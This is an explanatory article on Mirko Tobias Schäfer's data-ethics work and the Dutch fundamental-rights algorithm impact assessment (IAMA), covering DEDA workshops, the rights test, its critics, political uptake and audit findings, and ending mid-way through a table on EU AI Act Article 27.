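# Mirko Tobias Schäfer and the Dutch fundamental-rights algorithm impact assessment (IAMA)

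## Schäfer's path from media studies to data ethics for government, up to 2020

Mirko Tobias Schäfer is a media scholar and Associate Professor of AI, Data & Society at Utrecht University. He co-wrote the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), a questionnaire that Dutch government bodies use to judge whether they may deploy an algorithm in light of fundamental rights. His co-authors were the law professor Janneke Gerards, the technology consultant Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis, who trained in law and human rights and works with Schäfer at the Data School, a research and teaching platform he co-founded. Muis told Utrecht University's Centre for Digital Humanities that the Data School had already built a similar instrument for data ethics when the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (the Interior Ministry) sought such an assessment in 2020.

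An algorithm is a set of instructions that turns input data into a result, such as a score for how likely a household is to fall into debt. Programmers write some algorithms by hand, and machine-learning software derives others from past cases. An impact assessment is a structured study of a plan's likely consequences, ideally done while the organisation can still change or drop the plan. Fundamental rights are rights that a constitution, a treaty or EU law protects, such as equal treatment, data protection and an effective remedy.

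EU data protection law already requires one such inquiry, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before an organisation processes personal data in ways that carry a high risk for people. In *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021) consider the DPIA useful for checking compliance with that law, but point out that it does not examine the values a project carries or changes. Much of Schäfer's work for government addresses that gap.

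### From users to data

Schäfer first studied internet users. In *Bastard Culture!* (2011), he examined hackers, fan communities and Web 2.0 applications, the sites whose users supply the content, and concluded that the culture industry had extended itself into the users' domain. His view was less cheerful than that of many commentators of the 2000s, who hailed amateurs on the web as heroes who had turned from consumers into producers. Some participation is explicit, as when a hacker deliberately modifies a device. Much of it is implicit, because a platform's design makes users' uploading, tagging and clicking valuable to the company, whether or not they mean to contribute. Claudio Coletta, reviewing the book for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, credited Schäfer with treating the two as intertwined and with bringing out the "dark side" of the implicit kind. Schäfer continued to look for political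 consequences in design choices when he moved on to public administration.

Schäfer's move from media studies to data ethics began when media students at Utrecht wanted to learn how to analyse what happens on online platforms and their department could not pay for the extra teaching. In 2013 Schäfer and Thomas Boeschoten, then a master's student, founded the Utrecht Data School, now called Data School, and looked for outside organisations that would pay. Schäfer and van Schie (2019) call it an "entrepreneurial platform" in *Utrecht Data School*. Each half-year course takes on questions from three partners, typically public bodies, media organisations or companies. Students from any discipline spend three months learning to collect, clean and visualise data and another three working on a partner's question, usually in the partner's offices. The contract promises best effort but does not guarantee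 a polished product.

The city of Gouda, for instance, had the country's highest risk of home burglary. It had analysed data on offenders and victims but knew little about surroundings, so students compared burglary records with tree cover, street lamps, dog ownership, neighbourhood WhatsApp groups and the position of kitchens. Trees, WhatsApp groups and kitchen position all correlated with burglaries. The students could not verify that the WhatsApp groups affected burglaries. Street-facing kitchens seemed a more plausible factor, since residents who spend the evening in a living room at the back do not notice what happens in the street. The students also found that the national statistics office and the city drew district boundaries differently, which misrepresented the burglaries in two cases. The city and the police agreed to keep using the analysis for two years.

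Besides income, such projects gave the researchers an inside view of how an organisation handles data, and Schäfer came to regard paid services as a research method. In his chapter *Inside Datafication* (2024), he compares this approach with a 1931 study of Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost its main employer. The sociologists there organised a clothing drive and sewing classes, which helped the residents and won the trust the research needed.

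### Who pays, and what it costs

A group that takes money from the governments it studies has a reason to judge them leniently. Schäfer and van Schie report that colleagues usually see dependence on partners as the model's greatest challenge, a view they reject. Data School holds at least three meetings with partners, and it refuses projects on ethical grounds or where a partner would limit its freedom to do and publish research. The School is not-for-profit and tries to keep enough capital to run the course with a single partner, so that it never has to accept a project for the money alone. Its *Impact Stories* (2024) repeats the commitment to independence and autonomy in general terms.

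This is a reasonable answer to the danger of one overbearing client, but it does less about more gradual pressures. Most contracts ran for three to six months, and Schäfer conceded to Masson and van Es in *Interview on Entrepreneurial Research* (2018) that staff sometimes dropped promising research because the next paid project was waiting. There is also little evidence about refusals. The only case Schäfer and van Schie describe in any detail is a maker of construction fasteners, which they turned away because it fell outside their preferred fields but later accepted.

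In the same interview Schäfer placed himself in an old dispute among communication scholars. Paul Lazarsfeld, one of the Marienthal researchers, later did what he called administrative research, carried out in the service of a public or private agency. Critics objected that it left out the wider social and political context. Schäfer argues that close description of organisations supplies the evidence for criticism, and that a researcher on the spot can also get people to change what they do. Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022), including Schäfer, are blunter about the drawback in their chapter *Public Values and Technological Change*. They write that selling workshops and shaping clients' data practices makes the researchers "complicit", but gives them insight and influence that a mere observer would not have.

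### Studying culture through data

*The Datafied Society* (Schäfer and van Es, 2017) was the theoretical counterpart to the School's practical work. It collects essays on how humanities scholars can use data to study culture without taking the data at face value. Its central concept is datafication, the translation of everyday activities and social interaction into information that a computer can tabulate and analyse. In their introduction, van Es and Schäfer reject the label "big data" because it makes the phenomenon sound new. They prefer the term "computational turn", for a change that began with the electronic computers of the 1950s.

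Van Es and Schäfer argue that to turn social life into data, somebody has to decide what to count, which categories to use and what to leave out. A dashboard or chart hides those decisions and makes the result look objective, and therefore persuasive to managers and policymakers. Van Es and Schäfer adopt the geographer Rob Kitchin's list of four fallacies about big data: that the data capture a whole domain, make theory unnecessary, are free of human bias, and have a meaning that does not depend on context. They argue that scholars should learn enough about the mathematical models to question them, and should do so where organisations use the models, rather than avoid data analysis. In her review of the volume, Ester Appelgren found that it moved between two possibilities, that digital analysis will harm humanities scholarship and that it will strengthen critical interpretation.

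Besides editing the book and co-writing its introduction, Schäfer contributed a chapter on research ethics with Gerwin van Schie and Irene Westra. The three had scraped patient data from an online platform, and they used the experience to examine how poorly existing guidelines, especially on informed consent, fit this kind of research. They then proposed a way to organise such projects so that researchers could conduct them ethically. Another chapter, by van Es, Nicolás López Coombs and Boeschoten, offers researchers a series of questions about each stage of a data analysis. By then the School was already trying out the same question-based approach with civil servants.

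### The Data Ethics Decision Aid

Dutch municipalities had reason to want help, because in 2014 and 2015 central government handed them most social welfare tasks, including youth care and assistance for the unemployed. Many turned to data analysis to cope with the extra work. Some projects ended badly. Amsterdam breached privacy by analysing the Facebook data of teenagers who hung around in public spaces, and in February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a national system that combined many data sources to detect benefit fraud.

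The City of Utrecht commissioned a guideline for data ethics from the School in 2016. Aline Franzke, then a master's student in applied ethics, developed it with Schäfer and others, drawing on interviews with eight experts in and around the municipality and repeated trials with its staff. According to Franzke and colleagues, the first prototype was too much like a list of values and gave little guidance on actual projects. Version 1.0 of the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), from November 2016, included a step in which participants considered their project using ethical theories such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Academics managed this step well but civil servants found it confusing, and in version 2.0 the developers replaced it with a comparison between the project and the organisation's own values.

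DEDA is a poster about a metre wide, with an accompanying manual. Four to eight people sit around it at a table for most of a three- to four-hour workshop. They might be data analysts, a project manager, the data protection officer, a policy adviser, a subject expert and sometimes the alderman or alderwoman, the local politician in charge. In Utrecht University's *We want to take part in shaping the digital society*, Muis likened it to the Game of the Goose, a board game with a spiral track. The designers used a spiral so that nobody could read all the questions from one chair and participants would have to read them aloud to each other. They hoped this would get junior staff talking in front of their bosses. A facilitator from the School keeps the discussion going, and one participant writes down what the group decides.

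Version 2.0 has 46 questions, most of them in 11 clusters. Six clusters deal with data: algorithms, sources, anonymisation, visualisation, access and reuse. The other five deal with responsibility, communication, transparency, privacy and bias. Few of the questions call for just a yes or no, because the developers wanted to avoid a checklist.

### One project around the table

In October 2018 a small municipality brought to a DEDA session a plan for an algorithm that would identify residents at high risk of financial trouble, so that it could offer them help in time. A relatively large share of its residents had money problems. According to Siffels and colleagues, the group agreed at the start that the goal was residents' wellbeing, and repeatedly returned to how residents would feel about receiving the offer at their door. An unannounced visit from an official can seem patronising and invasive.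 Participants wanted the offer to come without a label or obligation.

Siffels and colleagues recount only this part of the conversation, but the poster's other questions can also be applied to the plan. One of the opening questions asks who could be affected by the project, which here includes residents whom the algorithm wrongly flags and those in trouble whom it misses. Under "algorithms", someone on the team has to explain how the model works, and then do so in terms the public would understand. Under "sources", the team discusses the quality of the data and whether they have an expiry date, since rent arrears from years ago may no longer predict anything.

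Anonymising the list, a common answer to privacy worries, would defeat its purpose, because the municipality needs names and addresses to offer people help. The questions about who can see the list and who monitors access therefore matter more. The plan's greatest danger is probably reuse, since a fraud team could want a list of people close to insolvency. The bias cluster includes a question about this "function creep", the later use of results for another purpose.

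In the responsibility and communication clusters, the team must name the person ultimately responsible and plan for failure. Under transparency, the team considers whether residents can object or opt out, which is hard for people who do not know they are on a list. The privacy cluster involves the data protection officer and the DPIA. Under bias, the team looks for feedback loops. If officials visit one neighbourhood more often, they will record more problems there, and a model trained on those records will send them back.

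At the end, participants name their organisation's three most important values and compare them with their earlier answers. They decide whether to continue with the project, and on what conditions, and leave with action points and a written record. Franzke and colleagues regard the record as a basis for accountability because journalists, council members or citizens could ask to see it.

### What the sessions revealed about government

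The School also used each workshop for research. At least two researchers attended, and Siffels and colleagues analysed their notes from eleven sessions. The School had worked with more than sixty organisations in total. They found that civil servants were good at thinking about the public interest, noticeably better than employees of the few companies they had visited, but that their knowledge of data was much more uneven. At one large municipality, participants did not understand the difference between anonymising and pseudonymising data. At another, the only reason participants could give for the project's techniques was that an outside contractor had recommended them. The data protection officer there first heard of the project at the workshop and told the researchers afterwards that he would never approve it.

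Officials also made political choices without recognising them as political. One large government organisation planned to modernise its website and was considering showing each visitor different information. During the session, participants realised that this affected citizens' equal access to government information and concluded that they had no mandate to decide it themselves.

Zaanstad had made DEDA binding for predictive data projects, and other municipalities also began to require ethical reviews. In one big city where the council required them, project managers described the workshop as a *moetje*, something one has to do. Some participants thought that a project would be ethically sound once they had answered all the questions. Others could no longer easily change their project's design and used the session to find a better way to present it, for example by calling it a pilot. The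 researchers tell clients that they cannot approve a project, but they saw each project for only an afternoon and do not know what happened next.

The evidence that DEDA works is modest. Franzke and colleagues collected 136 questionnaires at twelve workshops in 2018 and early 2019. Participants rated their own knowledge of data ethics before and after the workshop, and the ratings rose on all five questions, most among those who had started low. The researchers acknowledge that these are self-reports from workshops they moderated themselves. One would also expect almost any decent training to raise such ratings, and the rise is weak evidence that the projects improved. In a separate 2019 study based on three cases and eight interviews, Van Wijk found that DEDA gave structure to reflection and made data ethics concrete, and recommended using it earlier in a project.

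DEDA has since reached version 4.0 (Data School, *Data Ethics Decision Aid*, 2026). Utrecht University (2025) also announced a version for media organisations, which Data School was developing with the publisher DPG Media for use from 2026.

DEDA's main limitation for government is the standard it applies. The developers chose not to prescribe norms, and they concede that two teams could settle similar cases differently. Participants list the applicable laws in answer to one question, but DEDA contains no legal test for whether a project complies with them. A team that measures its plan against its organisation's values can be satisfied with a plan that violates someone's rights. Fundamental rights bind a municipality whatever values it professes, and an assessment based on them needs a way to determine when an infringement is too serious to justify.

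## The 2021 assessment and how it works

While municipalities were trying out DEDA, the Dutch tax authority was wrongly treating thousands of parents as fraudsters. It paid parents a childcare allowance and used a self-learning algorithm to score applications for the risk of errors. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials examined the highest-scoring applicants. They often demanded the whole allowance back over small mistakes, which left families owing tens of thousands of euros. By a count widely cited in 2021, this happened to about 26,000 parents, many of them dual nationals or members of ethnic minorities. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's methods were discriminatory, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021 over the benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*.

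The algorithm only helped choose whom to examine. Officials and a harsh repayment policy caused much of the damage, so inspecting the software alone would have missed it.

Muis told the Centre for Digital Humanities that the scandal was an example of why government needed to monitor its algorithms better. The Interior Ministry had put out a general request and selected the proposal that Muis wrote with Schäfer, Gerards and Vankan. With DEDA as a forerunner, they soon had a prototype, which they tested intensively for four months with several government organisations.

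The four signed the assessment jointly, so their individual contributions can only partly be inferred. The contribution of Gerards, the law professor, is the easiest to identify. According to the endnotes, the method for grading the seriousness of an infringement is loosely based on her earlier work and on a 2020 proposal by the legal scholar Heleen Janssen.

Version 1 of the IAMA appeared in Dutch in 2021. Its 99-page English translation, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), is known as the FRAIA.

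### Who takes part and what they write down

In *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten & Algoritmen (IAMA)*, Schäfer (2021) presents the tool as a structural review that supports the development, procurement, implementation and monitoring of algorithms. A government body should preferably start the assessment before committing to an algorithm, but it can also use the questions to reflect on one already in use. Whoever commissions the algorithm is primarily responsible for getting the assessment done.

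A project leader, a legal adviser and an expert in the field where the organisation will use the algorithm take part in all four stages. Others join for the questions that need them. For instance, data scientists and developers discuss accuracy, while the data protection officer and the chief information security officer deal with data security. The IAMA lists citizen panels and interest groups only as possible participants, who can help define the problem, the aims and the values at stake, and consider the effects on citizens.

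Participants enter their names and roles at the start of each part. For every question, they record the answer and the main considerations and choices behind it, so that the organisation can later account for its decision. They can copy answers between the DPIA and the IAMA, but the DPIA cannot replace the IAMA, because an algorithm can harm people in ways unrelated to personal data.

### Why, what and how

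Part 1 is about why the organisation wants an algorithm. The team describes its plan so that an outsider could understand it, and explains why an algorithm would solve the problem better than a non-digital method. It then states its aims as concretely as it can, because it will later have to measure the algorithm against them. "Protection of national security" is too vague. Saving staff time is an acceptable aim, and the example in the IAMA includes a specific number of jobs to cut. If the team has several aims, it ranks them.

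Next, the team lists the public values that support using the algorithm and those it may harm. If values conflict, the team only needs to note this for now. The rest of Part 1 is stricter. An algorithm that will probably affect fundamental rights needs a legal basis that is clear enough for people to foresee the consequences and includes guarantees against arbitrary decisions. Without one, the organisation cannot use the algorithm. The team must also name the person ultimately responsible and sketch an exit strategy, since a project can go so far that nobody dares to stop it. If the organisation cannot safeguard the division of responsibilities, it must also abandon the plan.

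Part 2 covers what the organisation will build or buy, starting with the data. Participants examine where the data come from, whether they are complete and accurate, and whether they measure the right thing. The IAMA illustrates the last problem with a system trained to tell huskies from wolves. It had learned to distinguish the backgrounds instead, because most of the husky photographs showed grass and most of the wolf photographs showed snow. Participants also check who has access to the data, whether the system logs that access, and how long the organisation may keep the data.

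The second half of Part 2 covers the algorithm. If people wrote the rules, the team considers whether experts agree on them. If software derived the rules from past cases, the team considers how it learned and what data it used. An organisation that buys its algorithm must still be able to explain how it works.

The team has to state how often the algorithm is wrong, and in which direction. The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of cases the algorithm classifies correctly, but this can mislead. Suppose 10 of 1,000 benefit claimants commit fraud. A model that clears everyone is right in 99% of cases but finds no fraud. A second model that flags all ten fraudsters along with 90 honest claimants is right in 91% of cases, but nine out of ten people it flags are innocent. The IAMA makes a similar point with a test for a fatal disease, where a high overall score is worth little if the errors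 are patients whose disease the test missed.

Part 3 covers how the organisation will use the results. Its introduction claims that an algorithm in itself has no undesired effects, and that these always come from its use, its context or the decisions people attach to it. This is hard to reconcile with the warnings about biased data in Part 2, but it does direct attention to what went wrong at the tax authority after the algorithm had produced its scores.

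Here the team describes which decisions will depend on the output and what role people will have in them. Officials need enough knowledge and authority to challenge a result, and the organisation needs enough qualified staff to review and adjust the algorithm in later years. The team also considers stigma and discrimination, citizens' legal protection, and what it will tell the public. An algorithm trained on data from one neighbourhood may give wrong results in another with a different population, so the team specifies where and for how long it will use the algorithm. It also plans evaluations and audits in advance, because attention tends to fade once a system is running.

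### The seven steps of the rights test

Part 4 contains the legal test that DEDA lacked. The team first identifies each fundamental right that the algorithm affects or may affect, then takes each right through the remaining steps separately.

An annex groups the rights into four clusters. Rights related to the person include privacy, data protection and physical integrity, as well as social and economic rights such as social security. Freedom rights include freedom of expression, religion and association, and the right to vote. Equality rights protect people against arbitrary treatment and direct or indirect discrimination. Procedural rights include good administration, an effective remedy and a fair trial. The team must at least examine equal treatment, data protection and the procedural rights for every algorithm. Whether other rights are relevant depends on the field. Software that detects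 hate speech, for example, is likely to affect freedom of expression.

In step two the team looks for specific legislation on the right in question. Some laws regulate a right so fully that the team only has to check its plan against them and can skip the other steps for that right. The IAMA treats EU data protection law this way and refers the team to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

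Equal-treatment law is more complicated because it has different rules for direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people differently on a protected ground such as race or gender. In the areas the legislation covers, only the exceptions it lists can justify this. Indirect discrimination means using a seemingly neutral criterion, such as language, that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify this on broader grounds, by meeting requirements roughly like those in the rest of the test.

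In step three, the team grades the seriousness of the infringement as red, yellow or green, based on which aspect of the right the algorithm affects and how heavily. The closer the effect comes to the core of the right, meaning the values the right exists to protect, the more serious it is. For privacy, these values include personal autonomy, dignity and identity. Freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic serves as the example for the scale. The grade determines how much the team then has to prove.

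| Grade | Pandemic example | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Red: serious | Full lockdown, with fines | Compelling reasons, including rigorous evidence that the algorithm will achieve its aims, and aims that are weighty in themselves |
| Yellow: medium | Partial lockdown, with fines for breaking certain rules | A careful justification, with more evidence than for green but less than for red |
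| Green: less serious | Limited measures, such as a duty to give notice of an event | An ordinary justification; the team has more freedom to choose between tools |

In step four the team copies its aims from Part 1. In step five it assesses suitability, the empirical question of whether the algorithm will achieve those aims. A municipality that wants to predict debt, for example, should compare the algorithm's predictions with the judgement of the professionals who now do the work. It should also weigh the cost of developing and auditing the system against any expected savings. If the grade is red, a large number of false positives or false negatives can be reason enough to drop the plan.

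Step six covers necessity and subsidiarity, the requirement that no less harmful means would achieve the same aim. The team compares other algorithms and non-algorithmic methods, and looks for ways to reduce the harm. A second annex lists options such as reweighting the training data, starting with a limited trial, setting an end date in the regulation and holding regular audits. If the team adopts one of these, it repeats the test to check whether the infringement becomes less serious. If doubts about necessity remain under a red or yellow grade, the IAMA says there is very good reason to consider abandoning the algorithm.

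Step seven is balancing, or proportionality in the narrow sense. An algorithm may work well and have no better alternative, yet still harm a right more than its aims justify. The more serious the infringement, the more important the aims must be.

### A fraud algorithm put to the test

The text from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations includes a completed form for a fictitious algorithm that predicts social security fraud. The aims of using the algorithm are to combat fraud, make good use of public money and work efficiently. The form has a row for each of three rights.

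For data protection, the entry gives the applicable law and refers everything else to the DPIA.

The second row concerns indirect discrimination based on national origin. The grade is red because the algorithm would lead officials to check certain groups for fraud sooner than others, which could stigmatise them, and because national origin is a legally suspect ground. The algorithm passes the suitability test, and it passes the necessity test if the organisation takes measures to reduce the harm. It fails the balancing test because, even with those measures, a protected group could still suffer a heavy and stigmatising disadvantage that the benefits do not outweigh.

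The third row covers the right to an effective remedy. Citizens can challenge decisions in the normal way and the procedure is sufficiently transparent, but people often find it harder to know what to contest when an algorithm was involved. The authors consider this a minor infringement and grade it green. The algorithm passes, provided that extra attention is given to explanation and communication.

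The form has no box for an overall verdict, but according to the flow chart at the front, an organisation completes the IAMA successfully only if the rights test has a positive outcome. The natural reading is that one failure is enough to block this version of the algorithm, and that good legal protection cannot make up for discrimination. The organisation can still change the design or choose an alternative, then repeat the process. Since the justification for indirect discrimination must meet roughly the same requirements as the test, a failure in the second row would probably also mean that the plan is unlawful.

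The example is thin as a model of reasoning. Its reasons for suitability and necessity are just "because" followed by dots, and these are the entries for which a real team would need evidence. The case is also unusually clear. A team whose algorithm disadvantaged people with irregular incomes, for example, would find much less guidance on whether to grade it red or yellow.

### How much freedom the team has

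The IAMA acknowledges that there is no objectively right answer to whether an algorithm touches the core of a right or only its edge, and that nobody can formulate hard criteria for the final balancing. A team that already wants its algorithm can therefore grade a serious infringement as yellow, which lowers the standard of proof in the later steps, and then describe fighting fraud as important enough to justify the remaining infringement. The completed form would look thorough, but the assessment would not have changed the team's decision.

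They answer that people from different disciplines should discuss the grade openly and explain in writing why they chose it. This has some merit, since judges also weigh rights against public interests without a formula, and a written argument gives a council member, an auditor or a court something specific to challenge. A team would find it awkward to defend a green grade for a system that singled out people of foreign origin. The legal requirements in the earlier parts also limit what the team can argue away.

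But a judge is independent and hears the person whose rights are at stake. In the IAMA the organisation assesses its own plan, and version 1 does not assign an outsider to approve the grade. The rights test also has the narrowest mix of disciplines, since the IAMA requires only the project leader, the domain expert and the legal adviser to take part. The data scientist who knows the error rates does not have to be there. Elsewhere the IAMA calls it desirable to involve citizens in the rights test, but the test's list of participants does not include them. The list is not exhaustive, so an organisation may invite more people, but a team in a hurry can keep to the minimum.

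In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Alessandro Mantelero (2024), a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, criticises the tool for grading seriousness without considering likelihood. A severe harm could therefore receive the same colour whether it is almost certain or very improbable. Mantelero is right about this. Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* includes the likelihood of an infringement among the matters that users consider, but in version 1 it is not one of the two factors that determine the grade. Error rates come up in Part 2 and again under suitability, and a careful team could use them to estimate how many people the algorithm will harm, but nothing obliges it to do so when it picks a colour.

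He also objects that the tool trades effectiveness against rights and puts rights on the same level as other interests. The list of public values in Part 1 supports him, since it places equality and respect for vulnerable groups alongside the efficient use of resources. The treatment of alternatives also supports him. If another method is slightly less effective but less harmful, the IAMA gives no firm rule and recommends an open discussion. Even when a less harmful method would still achieve the aim, the IAMA calls its use "desirable", which is weak wording for a requirement of subsidiarity. The red grade gives rights some priority because it requires weightier aims, but that protection again depends on the team's choice of colour.

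Mantelero's remaining complaint, that the questions about data and security are not connected to particular rights, is only partly fair. The explanation of the first step of the rights test links careful handling of data to discrimination and data protection, and includes an instruction to reuse earlier answers. But participants have to make the connection themselves, and the people who answered the data questions may no longer be taking part.

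The Spanish consumer organisation CECU (2025) compared several models for assessing effects on fundamental rights. It praised the Dutch model for its guided process, multidisciplinary input and strong culture of reflection, but found that it needs facilitation to keep assessments from being superficial. Data School thinks organisations can generally use the tool on their own, though it offers moderators for newcomers and a one-day course for those who want to train their own moderators. A good moderator can make a team explain why it chose yellow over red, but under version 1 the team can still choose yellow.

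## Political uptake and Schäfer's public case for accountable algorithms, 2022 to 2026

Version 1 of the IAMA was optional, so a government body could deploy an algorithm without using it. From 2022, Dutch politicians debated whether to make it mandatory. Schäfer has contributed to the debate mainly by explaining to officials in the Netherlands and Brussels what he thinks an assessment should examine.

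### Looking beyond the model

The year after he and Muis spoke at the European Parliament, Schäfer told Utrecht University that most assessment tools "look at the models themselves". Their users check whether a model is biased and whether its data are accurate. He considers these checks important but objects that they leave out why an organisation wants an algorithm and how it plans to use the output. He also wants the organisation to consider whether it could justify any effect on fundamental rights to the public, the media and the courts, or whether it should change the design or drop the algorithm.

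Schäfer gives no figures for his claim about "most" tools, but there is good evidence that harm can arise outside the model. The benefits scandal is the best-known case, and a more recent one involves the agency that now pays the same childcare allowance. Since 2022 the agency has used an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a large sum and offer them a personal adviser before they get into debt. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the algorithm had found most of them.

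The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in May 2025 that the algorithm had serious flaws. It also worried that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for supervision or fraud detection, because colleagues who investigated abuse could read the advisers' notes. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which relays reporting by *de Volkskrant*, the agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026. The IAMA's questions about access to data and use of the results, if answered honestly, might have revealed who could read the notes, which a test of the model's accuracy would not have shown.

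Mantelero's criticism of the IAMA shows a drawback of including the organisation's context. Unlike a narrow technical check, the IAMA leaves room for a team to argue that discrimination is acceptable because the system saves money, even if the rights test should lead them to reject that argument.

### Who should hold government to account

In *Mirko Schäfer*, an Aarhus University interview, Schäfer describes a wider ambition to adapt a democracy's traditional checks and balances to a digital society. He assigns much of this work to people outside the organisation that uses the algorithm. Parties on city councils can examine contracts with software suppliers, and citizens can sit on municipal ethics committees. Parents on a school board can question the purchase of Google Classroom and propose an open-source alternative. He also wants journalists with enough knowledge of technology and business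 to investigate procurement and companies' terms of service.

Schäfer extends the argument to the cloud services that public administration, schools and hospitals rely on. Dependence on a supplier affects citizens even if they do not notice it, so he wants them represented when government regulates or buys these services. Version 1 of the IAMA is less demanding because it leaves citizen panels optional.

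He describes algorithm registers, which cities in Finland, France and the Netherlands have tried, as a source of "more information for scrutiny and eventually accountability". A register can help a journalist or council member find an algorithm, but accountability also requires somebody to read the entry, understand it and have the power to act.

In her July 2024 slides, *FRAIA*, Muis likewise calls the IAMA one measure among several and lists what else is needed: lawmakers who understand technology, organisations that use it responsibly, and inspectorates, laboratories and trusted third parties that can check the results. This partly answers the objection that an organisation using the IAMA assesses its own plan. It also means the tool depends on institutions its developers do not control.

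Schäfer has an interest in whether using the IAMA becomes a legal duty. Data School trains officials in the Netherlands and abroad to use it, and a legal duty would probably increase demand for that training. He also sits on expert panels and ethics committees for public bodies. These interests don't make his argument wrong, but his accounts of the tool's success need outside confirmation.

### From a parliamentary motion to a recommendation

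In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion asking the cabinet to require impact assessments before the government uses algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A second motion, in 2023, concerned high-risk algorithms and the Algorithm Register, a public database where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Motions put political pressure on the cabinet but do not create a legal duty.

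Schäfer told Aarhus University that a large majority in parliament had opted to make the IAMA mandatory for all public management organisations. Parliament did want to move in that direction, but his statement is easy to misread as a description of the law. The 2022 motion also concerned only algorithms that evaluate or make decisions about people, not all algorithms in the public sector.

The cabinet's commitment was narrower still. In a 2025 letter to the Senate, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, State Secretary Eddie van Marum of the Interior Ministry recalled a 2022 agreement within central government to examine how new high-risk AI systems affect human rights. Organisations could use the IAMA "or a comparable instrument", such as the AI Impact Assessment developed by the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management.

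Parliament's 2022 request would cover a formula that municipal staff wrote by hand to rank welfare recipients for inspection, because it evaluates people. The cabinet's agreement would not, because municipalities are not part of central government and a fixed formula may not count as AI. The agreement covers only new high-risk systems, so it also excludes those that ministries already run.

The letter, dated 18 December 2025, responded to a March 2023 promise to the Senate that government bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human-rights assessments of their AI. Van Marum replied that these bodies were themselves responsible for assessing the effects on fundamental rights. His ministry recommended the IAMA and encouraged publication. It was exploring a more binding rule for specific types of algorithm, which required consulting other ministries, agencies, and local and regional government.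 He promised an answer before the end of 2026.

The ministry updated the IAMA in February 2026. Later that year, in its *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Interior Ministry announced an online form and said it would stress the importance of assessments for "impactful algorithms" as well as high-risk AI. In Dutch government guidance, an algorithm is impactful if it has direct legal effects on people or organisations or influences how government categorises a person or group. This category can include simple software that does not count as AI, so it comes closer to what parliament had asked for. But the ministry still only encouraged organisations to do the assessment. No binding Dutch rule had come to light by early December 2026, a few weeks before Van Marum's deadline.

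### What auditors found

The ministry recommends the IAMA in the Algorithm Framework, its guidance on responsible use of algorithms, and encourages organisations to publish their assessments in the Algorithm Register. Neither the recommendation nor the Register is legally binding.

The Register has grown quickly since its launch in 2022. It held 675 algorithms at the start of 2025, 1,000 by September, and more than 1,300 from over 500 government bodies in April 2026, according to Digital Government's *Algorithms*. Members of parliament still worried about gaps. Ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and the House also pressed them to register other impactful algorithms.

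Van Marum nevertheless decided, for the time being, against a legal duty to register. In a September 2025 letter to the House, the Interior Ministry's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, he proposed turning the Algorithm Framework into a standard that independent IT auditors could apply. An organisation's leadership would then have to answer to elected representatives, such as a municipal council, for the auditor's findings. Central supervisors could build on the same process. This resembles the checks and balances Schäfer wants, but it depends on organisations knowing the framework and keeping decent records.

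Van Marum also announced two studies by the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal audit service, and the results appeared in October 2026. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the auditors examined how eight central government organisations, including the tax authority, used the framework. Six had barely known of it beforehand, and staff who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three of the eight could largely substantiate that their algorithm complied with EU data protection law, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose.

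The auditors also found that the framework concentrates on AI and pays less attention to other algorithms, such as those for automated risk selection. This gap matters because a simple scoring rule can send inspectors to the wrong people, just as a self-learning model can. The auditors proposed a decision tree that would show staff which requirements apply to their type of algorithm at its current stage.

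For the second study they checked 37 Register entries from ten central government organisations. Staff had almost always completed the administrative fields properly. The field for the algorithm's advantages and disadvantages contained almost only advantages, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries. The field for impact assessments was empty in about 25 of the 37 entries, or two thirds.

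An empty assessment field may mean that the organisation skipped a necessary assessment, that it did one but failed to mention it, or that the algorithm was too harmless to need one. A citizen reading the entry cannot tell which, and that defeats much of the Register's purpose. Software from outside suppliers is even harder to trace. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. *Persoonlijk begeleiden* was not in the Register.

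The figures on voluntary uptake are more encouraging, though they come from Muis, who co-wrote the IAMA. Muis reported in 2024 that over 20 Dutch government organisations had made it standard for high- and medium-risk algorithms. That is an achievement for a long, optional questionnaire, but the number is small compared with the 500 bodies in the Register two years later, although many of those may have no algorithm risky enough to need an assessment. Muis named lack of time and expertise as obstacles, along with uncertainty about who is responsible and which algorithms count as high-risk.

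### What Article 27 requires

The EU has gone further than the Netherlands by putting an assessment into law. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Other companies must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

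These systems are listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses including employment, education, law enforcement and access to public benefits. Critical infrastructure is also listed, but Article 27 exempts it. If the Act's conditions are met and the provider (the organisation that develops the system or has it developed) concludes that a listed system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the system does not count as high-risk and its user has no duty under Article 27. The provider must document this conclusion, and national authorities can demand to see it.

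artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* gives the six elements of the assessment. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented case, a municipality that wants an AI system to help decide applications for social assistance.

| Required element | What the municipality might write |
|---|---|
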